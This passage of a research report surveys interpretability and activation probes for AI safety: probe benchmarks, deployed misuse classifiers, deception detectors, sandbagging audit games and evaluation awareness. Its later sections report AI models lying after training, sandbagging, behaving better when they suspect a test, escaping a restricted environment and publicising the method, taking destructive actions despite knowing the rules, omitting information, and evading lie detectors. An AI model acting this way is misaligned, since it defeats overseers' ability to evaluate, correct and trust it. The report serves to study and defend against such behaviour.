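In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the idea to a whole model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace the model's neurons with features in every layer. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly features contribute to one another and to the answer. The graph also contains error terms, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism.

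That success rate can be very useful to someone investigating a known failure, who can try several versions of a prompt until one gives a readable graph. The rate is a bigger problem for assurance, because the prompts that matter most might be among the three quarters that don't give readable graphs. Each graph also covers just one prompt, so a readable graph of how the bank's assistant refused one request doesn't show how it would handle the next.

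### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 they tested whether the effort was worthwhile. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method was a real step towards understanding models, it should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. They compared it with a linear probe, which learns a single direction in the model's activations from labelled examples, on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

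The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test set contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety rules, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected features to do well on this test because a probe can pick up any accidental pattern in its training data, whereas a handful of meaningful features should capture what the prompts really have in common.

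Instead, the probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the reconstructed activations. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the real ones on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts. The remainder therefore contained some information about harmful intent, which mattered most for detecting unfamiliar attacks. This is direct evidence, though from one task on one model, that the remainder can contain information a safety team needs.

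The team gave several possible reasons for the poor result, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary may lack the right ones. They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping them as one tool among others. Similar results elsewhere also influenced this decision. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that features sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by the same researchers, says they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they had found a strong method to compare with.

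#### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detecting and steering on 500 concepts, using two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each response from 0 to 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluent English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3}$$

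Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give a combined score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero. A model that talks only about bridges therefore gets no credit if it ignores the question.

| Method | Detecting (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
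| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | |

No method in the table steered the model nearly as well as asking it to include the concept. Wu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning and a new method of their own, which did better than the methods in the table but not as well as prompting. For detecting concepts, the autoencoder's features did worse than a classifier that counts words and uses no information about the model. The concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoder's own features, which should have favoured it.

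Those descriptions caused much of the problem. When the researchers ignored the labels and used examples to choose the best feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a suitable feature, but the label pointed to a different one. This helps little when a safety team has to search millions of features by their labels. Better detection also did not improve steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered less well than the features.

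#### A partial rebuttal in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels made the AxBench result look worse than it was. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post by topic. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". They then kept only the 50 best matches for each site and adjusted the steering strength for each feature separately.

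Features chosen this way steered far better than those in AxBench. For several sites they came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but they did not match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison with prompting is a little unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. They also found that the language model grading the responses sometimes scored a concept zero when it was clearly present.

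The result is good evidence that some features have accurate labels and real effects. But because it covers only the 50 best matches, it doesn't show whether the dictionary has a good feature for a particular concept. For example, a good baseball feature wouldn't help a developer who is worried about leaked balances. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as "controlled" damage to a model, more useful for research than in products.

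### Finding concepts nobody has named

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that these comparisons test the wrong thing. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone must already suspect that harmful intent matters and collect examples of it. An autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose a concept or collect examples of it first, so it might find something nobody had thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues made this argument in 2024, saying they might not have predicted the role that the internal conflict feature played when Claude claimed to have forgotten a word.

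They also cite research on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first probed its activations for representations of "a black piece is here" and "a white piece is here", but the model encoded whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Designers must choose a probe's categories in advance, and the ones chosen here were slightly wrong. An autoencoder would not have required them to choose categories.

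When only a few examples are available, features may do better than simple directions. For several concepts, Templeton and colleagues computed a direction from the difference in activations on the few prompts that had led them to a feature. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. Proper probes are normally built from far more data, though, and the researchers say it is still unclear whether the advantage matters in practice.

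The Google DeepMind team found a practical use of this kind while preparing their data. They noticed that one of the best sparse autoencoder features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to treat questions as safe, so that it scored well on similar data but missed harmful questions. The researchers corrected the data before training, so the sparse autoencoder contributed to the near-perfect score of the probe that outperformed it.

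Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the flaw using probes alone, unless they had read the prompts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found similar flaws with simpler methods, for example by looking at which ordinary texts gave a probe its highest scores. Autoencoders therefore seem more plausible as tools for discovery than as detectors, but the evidence for discovery comes from a small number of examples, and in some of these a simpler method might have worked as well.

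## Detectors and training methods that use internal activations

Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests, and they take little enough computation to run on every conversation with a model. By January 2026 Google DeepMind had put probes into Gemini, and Anthropic had tried them on a month of real traffic to Claude. Some training methods also work directly on activations. Neither the probes nor these training methods explain a model's computation, so their value for safety depends on how often they fail and on what kinds of input.

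### How a probe works

Suppose the bank wants an alarm for requests about other people's balances. Its team collects several thousand conversations and labels each one 1 if it contains such a request and 0 if it doesn't. The team then runs them all through the model and saves the activation $x$ at one layer. Training finds a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ such that the score

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

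tends to be high for conversations labelled 1 and low for the rest. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model itself stays the same.

The team also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Teams commonly run the probe on harmless conversations and set the threshold so that only 1% of them trigger it. That rate may not hold for conversations unlike the ones tested.

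A probe gives each token a score, so a long conversation produces thousands of scores, and the probe's accuracy depends heavily on how they are combined. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests buried in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged all its scores missed 99% of the buried requests, because 50 harmful tokens out of 900,000 hardly affect the average. A probe that relied on its highest scores missed none of them but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, presumably because a few of 900,000 scores will be high by chance. The researchers chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of the buried requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

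### Probes for deceptive answers

Detecting a harmful request is easier than detecting a lie, because the request is in the text. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for deception in six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, all based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They had each model write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. The probes did no better than guessing on the smallest models. They reached 70% to 80% accuracy on the larger ones, and over 90% on a 7-billion-parameter version that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning.

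The researchers then deleted the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. In two of the models, they repeated this nearly 100 times before accuracy fell to chance. A developer who suppressed one "deception direction" in such a model would therefore leave dozens of others. Some of these directions may not concern deception, since arguments for wrong answers may differ from other arguments in many ways. Boxo and colleagues concede that asking a model to defend a wrong answer may not capture true deception.

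Their headline figure is accuracy, which combines misses and false alarms. A probe that is right 90% of the time could be flagging one honest answer in ten. The developers of another 2025 design, the Apollo probe, reported the two separately, saying that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code. The probe judges a whole response by its average score, but the code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on the same test fell to 73.2%, so the original 96% must have come with more than 1% false alarms.

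Small changes in the threshold can have even larger effects. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe designed to detect falsification by AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). When comparing a deceptive agent record with an honest one, the probe ranked them correctly 97.9% of the time. But at a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive records, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

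#### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests, researchers told the model to deceive. Safety teams worry more about a model that has learned to deceive during training, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something. Some of these models assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French. When she asked, they denied having any information about her gender, although their written reasoning showed that they had it.

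The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on these models and on ordinary prompted lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

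The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 when the researchers used a prompt to produce the same secretive behaviour, so the fine-tuning probably caused its drop. The Apollo probe was near chance even with the prompt, which suggests that it had never learned to recognise this kind of lie. It also failed partly because its threshold, which was set on ordinary conversations, was wrong for these models. Its scores still ranked lies above honest answers about 75% of the time.

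A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. But this result covers only lies that models were prompted to tell, and nobody has shown that it extends to lies they were trained to tell.

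Lie detectors other than probes also struggle with new kinds of lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to say whether they had lied. The models ranked lies above truths 95% of the time for kinds of lies in their training data, but only 70% to 75% of the time for other kinds. Training on lies that denied one type of ability helped with lies that denied another, but training on factual lies did not help with role play. The detectors appear to have learned the features of particular lies rather than a general sign of dishonesty. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All* reaches a similar conclusion about probes, and reports that matching probes to specific types of deception could do much better than using one universal probe. However, that matching was done in hindsight, and a safety team would have to know in advance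 which type to expect.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Take one that catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and apply it to 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful conversations | 950 | 50 |
| 9,999,000 harmless conversations | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

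The chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{950}{950 + 99{,}990} \approx 0.9\%$$

A person would need about 3,400 hours to check every alarm at two minutes each. If the system instead refused to answer whenever an alarm was raised, it would turn away about 100,000 innocent users to stop 950 others.

Catching more of the harmful conversations would barely raise the share of alarms that are genuine. Even if the detector caught all 1,000, 99% of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be genuine. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose thresholds.

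The other remedy is to recheck only the 100,940 flagged conversations with a second classifier that is slower and uses more computing power. If it has the same error rates as the first, and the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, about 900 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged, but the system now misses nearly 100 harmful conversations instead of 50. Developers can lower the first classifier's threshold to compensate, since a false alarm at that stage uses only a little computing power.

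### Probes in deployed systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system of this kind at Anthropic. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations from every layer while Claude is writing. If the score gets too high, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

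The probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, the probe needs about $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$ operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about eight billion per token.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. It used about a fortieth of the computing needed to check every exchange with a single language model, and Anthropic estimates the extra computing at around 1%. Even this low refusal rate would mean 5,000 refusals in the example's 10 million conversations, at least 4,000 of them mistaken.

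To measure accuracy, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight. The rate of 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts is lower than the previous generation's 0.019. But because there was only one success, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028, above the previous rate, so the attack data alone don't prove that the new system is stronger.

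Google DeepMind's evidence comes from tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These tests informed the probes the company later deployed. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge that reads each prompt.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
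| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another AI had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. It was nearly as accurate overall, but it missed twice as many gradual and disguised attacks, which are the ones a determined attacker would try. Kramár and colleagues also tested a combined system, in which the probe handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to the language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the language model's cost, although the margins of error were wide.

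Other work supports the claim that these detectors need little computing power. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that probes detected conversations with serious consequences about as well as medium-sized language models did, using roughly a millionth of the computing power.

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind papers both appeared in January 2026, too late for the February 2026 edition, which reported little use of interpretability in production systems. That statement now looks dated if a probe counts as interpretability, which is debatable. The Anthropic probe successfully uses a model's internal state, but nobody can tell from the direction $w$ what the model was computing.

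### One layer of defence

In the worked example, a conversation that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being harmful, down from 1 in 10,000, and this reduction costs very little.

Layered safeguards work best when their errors are unrelated, and probes have an advantage here. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers scored the same attacks. The scores of two separate language models were more similar to each other than to the probe's. Combining the probe with one language model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, even though the probe takes almost no compute. The probe and the language model were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what each takes as input.

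Verifying a model is a different task from filtering conversations. The 95% in the example is an average over test conversations, and the missed 5% may all be of one kind. This matters little when filtering ordinary traffic, but an attacker who discovers that kind can evade the detector every time, and a model with a fault of that kind might never trigger it.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and asks the model about it. The model denies having one, and a probe that catches 31% of lies with 1% false alarms stays silent. (At that false alarm rate, 31% corresponds to the balanced accuracy of 0.65 in the tests on trained lies.) The chance that the model has the goal is now

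$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.69}{0.10 \times 0.69 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 7\%$$

The evaluator has learned very little. Asking the question 100 times would not help much, because the model's activations are likely to be similar each time. If the probe misses the first lie, it will probably miss most of the others.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors can contribute to an audit alongside other tools. The strong hope is that detectors can support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability, which they consider "well out of reach for current methods".

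Even if the detectors improve, it will still be hard to measure how well they work. Researchers need to test them on models they know are lying, and establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it tells people is itself a form of lie detection. They therefore tend to use test models whose lies they can already expose in some other way. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Hopkins and colleagues had a similar problem with individual answers and changed about a quarter of their labels after a closer check.

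### Training on internal states

Developers can also use activations to change a model. Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, train a model on harmful and harmless examples at once. If $h$ is the original model's activation on an example and $h'$ is the new model's, training tries to make

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h, h')\bigr)$$

small on harmful examples and $\lVert h - h' \rVert^2$ small on harmless ones. The first part turns the activation at least a right angle away from its old direction, so that the later layers no longer receive what they need to continue a harmful answer. The second part keeps the model's other behaviour as it was. The attraction is that many different attacks may lead to the same internal state, in which case the method would also block attacks that nobody has yet thought of.

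Latent adversarial training has a similar aim. Ordinary adversarial training attacks the model with prompts, whereas here developers disturb its activations:

$$\min_W \ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ L(h + \delta;\, W)$$

The inner step finds the disturbance $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that causes the worst behaviour as measured by $L$. The outer step adjusts the parameters $W$ so that the model behaves well despite this disturbance. This lets a developer train the bank's assistant against a state in which it would leak a balance, without knowing any prompt that produces that state. However, some disturbances may not correspond to any possible prompt, and a real attack may cause a disturbance larger than $\epsilon$.

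The gains from either method in deployed models are hard to isolate. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited circuit breakers among the algorithms that make models more robust, but did not say by how much. They also reported developers' own figures on prompt injection, the use of inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Success rates fell somewhat across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Those models combined many safeguards, so the fall cannot be attributed to any one of them.

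A related idea is to use a lie detector during training and reward the model for answers that pass. As with any monitor used in training, the model may learn to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested this idea with two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes its own answers during training and receives a score for each. If the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained this way gave deceptive answers to the overwhelming majority of questions, and the detector rarely flagged them. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, and a weaker detector led to only a moderate rise in lying. Presumably a model that keeps trying new answers has more chances to find one that fools the detector.

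*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the same research, adds that a strong penalty for drifting from the original model also helps. A 70% detection rate is a demanding condition, given that the Apollo probe reached 73.2% on a fairly easy test.

### Attackers and defenders

The International AI Safety Report notes that knowledge of models' internals has helped attackers as well as defenders, but suggests that further progress may favour the defenders of closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Only the developer can read a closed model's activations, so better tools for reading them help only the developer. The developer can also retrain a probe after an attack and block accounts that keep setting it off.

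Attackers and defenders have the same tools for an open-weight model, but defenders have fewer ways to use them. A probe is separate software, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Changes to the parameters are harder to avoid, but a short round of fine-tuning can often reverse them, as the November 2025 update reported for unlearning.

The advantage of closed models is limited because attackers can develop methods on open models and then try them on a closed one. They also learn something from every refusal. Kramár and colleagues, who had full access to Gemini's activations, say their techniques "do not significantly reduce" the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic's results are more encouraging, but its paid attackers were looking for answers to only eight fixed questions.

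Keeping the parameters private also prevents independent researchers from inspecting the model to check the developer's claims. *AgentDecept* partly avoids this problem by feeding records from Gemini agents to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probing that model's activations instead of Gemini's. Outsiders could monitor any closed model this way if they had its transcripts, but they would be measuring how the open model responds to the text, which may reveal nothing about the internal state of the model that wrote it.

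## Interpretability in safety audits of recent models

Someone has to examine a particular model in a limited time and judge whether anything is wrong with it, because a detector's average score on a test set doesn't settle whether that model is fit for release. Researchers have run such audits on models with faults they had planted, and developers now publish some evidence from the internals of their real models. So far, examining internals has been better at raising suspicions or making them more specific than at showing that a model has no faults.

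### Audits with a known answer

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise in which teams searched a model for an objective the organisers had planted in it. The organisers did not build harmless models as decoys, so the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly report a hidden objective in a harmless model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) took inspiration from this exercise for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and added the decoys. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Marks is a co-author. The paper studies sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. Developers decide how many safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous abilities, so a model that does badly on purpose could reach the public with too few safeguards.

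A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they scored below their ability on at least one test unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. With the trigger, their scores rose by at least 10 percentage points, which proved that they could do better. The other three models were harmless. Two of these and one of the sandbagging models also had odd habits, such as using many double negatives or switching languages mid-answer.

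A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had the models' parameters, the test transcripts and a weaker model that it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try out prompts and run probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model, with evidence that a referee found reasonably clear.

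| Model | What it really did | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". A developer who took that advice would have released a sandbagger and held back three harmless models. Coin tosses would get at most one model right about 19% of the time, so the first-phase score doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing. The pattern of errors is more informative, because the team suspected almost anything unusual but missed Cedar, whose wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes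 of a weaker model.

In an earlier practice round, the red team made little effort to hide anything. Reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, although the blue team missed one sandbagging model.

#### Probes against transcripts

In the first phase of the final round, the blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompting. It also ran deception probes of the same design as the Apollo probe, which did better. On many tests the probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as the double negatives. The team had difficulty knowing what score was normal for each kind of test and checking that the probes worked on these models.

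The probes' results were also hard to explain to others. An auditor can quote a suspicious line from a transcript and argue about what it means, but a score of 0.8 gives a referee little to judge. Taylor and colleagues think the probes would have somewhat improved the blue team's predictions, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them much.

The rules favoured the probes because the red team could train its models to evade checks on their answers but not detectors that read activations, although earlier research had shown that such training can work. However, the exercise was in one way harder than many real audits would be. The red team had trained its models directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbags as a result of its own reasoning might leave a trace in its chain of thought, though it might also adapt to the audit.

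The most effective method in the exercise was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test in question, which required no interpretation. This restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It works well for removing sandbagging but less well for detecting it, because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. The blue team also ran out of time. If it had trained the models on a hacking task, it would probably have caught Oak, and training Yew would probably have cleared that model. Some false alarms would have been difficult to avoid, including one over Baobab's answers to hard science questions.

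This may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term precaution, but warn that models with a planted trigger may recover more easily than models that sandbag without being trained to.

After the exercise, both teams tried additional internal methods, now knowing which models were sandbagging. Sparse autoencoders, probes trained specifically to recognise sandbagging, and adding noise to activations all showed some promise. But anyone who already knows which models are sandbagging can keep searching until they find a difference, and the researchers found no strong evidence that these methods would have succeeded during the exercise.

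### Internal evidence about real models

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. In these documents, evidence from inside the model has mostly been used to determine whether the model knew it was being tested, which the planted-fault exercises do not address.

The question became pressing in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model recognised many test scenarios as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Two outside evaluators, AISI and Apollo Research, also found that it was better at recognising tests than earlier models.

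Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests on its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests staged situations in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Haiku often wrote that the situation looked like a test, and Anthropic expected that the model was also aware of this when it didn't say so. The company therefore did not trust Haiku's behaviour in the tests "to be representative" of how it would act in a real emergency. Anthropic based this judgement on what the model wrote and had to guess about the cases where Haiku didn't mention a test. Activations might give better evidence in those cases.

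#### Suppressing the suspicion

One approach is to suppress whatever in the activations stands for "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves worse. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 that encodes the suspicion, the simplest version replaces each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a - (a \cdot d)\,d$$

which removes that direction and leaves the rest alone. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on inhibiting internal representations, next to one on how those representations changed during training. A further Anthropic card has a section on inhibiting the representations of test awareness in particular.

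If a model starts to misbehave under this treatment, its earlier good conduct probably depended in part on the suspicion. The intervention could also have damaged the model, so researchers need to remove an unrelated direction as a comparison. If nothing changes, the suspicion may not have mattered, or the model may have encoded it elsewhere as well. Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions that separated deceptive from honest arguments, so seeing no change after removing one direction is weak evidence that the suspicion didn't matter.

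#### Counting silent suspicions in Claude Mythos Preview

In its *System Card* of April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its "most capable frontier model to date". *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on that card, gives two measures of how often the model suspected a test. Written remarks about being tested were about 30% more common than with Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributed most of that increase to more frequent refusals and to changes in how the model phrased them. An analysis of activations found that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

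With a count like this, an evaluator can discard the transcripts in which the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests. The table shows the highest failure rate compatible with the remaining results at 95% confidence.

| Share of tests with suspicion | Tests left | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 29% | 710 | 0.4% |
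| 96% | 40 | 7.2% |

At 29%, the evaluator loses little. The bottom row uses a more recent figure from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on a December report by AISI. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Discarding all of these runs may be too strict, since a model can consider the possibility without believing it, but an evaluator who did discard them would have little left to rely on.

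The arithmetic is also optimistic because it assumes that suspicion occurs at random. The clear written cases of suspicion in Mythos Preview came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model learns that a misaligned AI has stolen it, and from scenarios explicitly presented as tests. An evaluator who discards these cases loses many of the tests designed to reveal the worst behaviour. The internal count also depends on the accuracy of the detector used, since any suspicion the detector misses stays among the 710 treated as clean.

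#### Whether a model knew that it was breaking a rule

Internal evidence has also helped Anthropic interpret misbehaviour that other tests had already exposed. Early versions of Mythos Preview acted recklessly to complete users' tasks. One escaped from a restricted environment and then posted how it had done so on public websites. Another shut down additional jobs when a user asked it to stop one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company's interpretability tools also detected features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and attempts to avoid suspicion.

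According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same unofficial notes, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features had a causal effect. The feature labels included "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such labels don't prove intent, as Templeton and colleagues warned about similar features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They are stronger evidence here because the investigators already knew that a model had left its restricted environment and needed the features only to help judge whether it had done so by accident.

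Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". A model that doesn't recognise that a file is off limits may only need clearer instructions, but one that represents the rule and breaks it anyway needs different training. Auditors often can't tell which problem they are dealing with from the model's answers alone, because a model can give a false account of its reasons.

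In another system card, Anthropic also used interpretability to examine a problem that behavioural tests had already found. In isolated cases, the model had left out concerning information, once about Anthropic itself and once about instructions it had received after a failure in the surrounding software. The company then monitored features to investigate these omissions.

#### The weight of the evidence in release decisions

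The published assessments use internal findings to qualify behavioural results. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5 first compares behaviour, placing the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. The finding about awareness then adds detail on the remaining bad behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". It added that this awareness had shown only modest effects on behaviour so far, but called it a trend that deserves close watching.

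Phrases such as "close observation" don't specify how much hidden awareness would have led the company to hold a model back. Without a threshold set in advance, an outsider can't tell whether the internal evidence could have changed the decision or only the wording of the card. The withheld Haiku results are a clearer case of test awareness changing how a developer counted its evidence, and the model's written remarks were enough to prompt that change. In all these examples, the company that made the model also ran the analysis.

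### Visible reasoning as a weakening source of evidence

Auditors and monitors have so far learned more from what models write than from their activations. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) judged the chain of thought to be the most informative signal available, and among the kinds of evidence that best convince decision-makers they need to act. Their report for AISI, *Loss of Oversight*, draws partly on interviews with 25 experts.

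Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including Bengio, had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this advantage might not last. They recommended that developers invest in monitoring chains of thought and consider how their design choices affect it.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring, since a model without that control can't easily clean up its reasoning for a monitor. By November, the company expected written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that reduce its usefulness. A model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down leaves a monitor with nothing to read, and one that can control what its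 written reasoning contains could leave out the part that matters.

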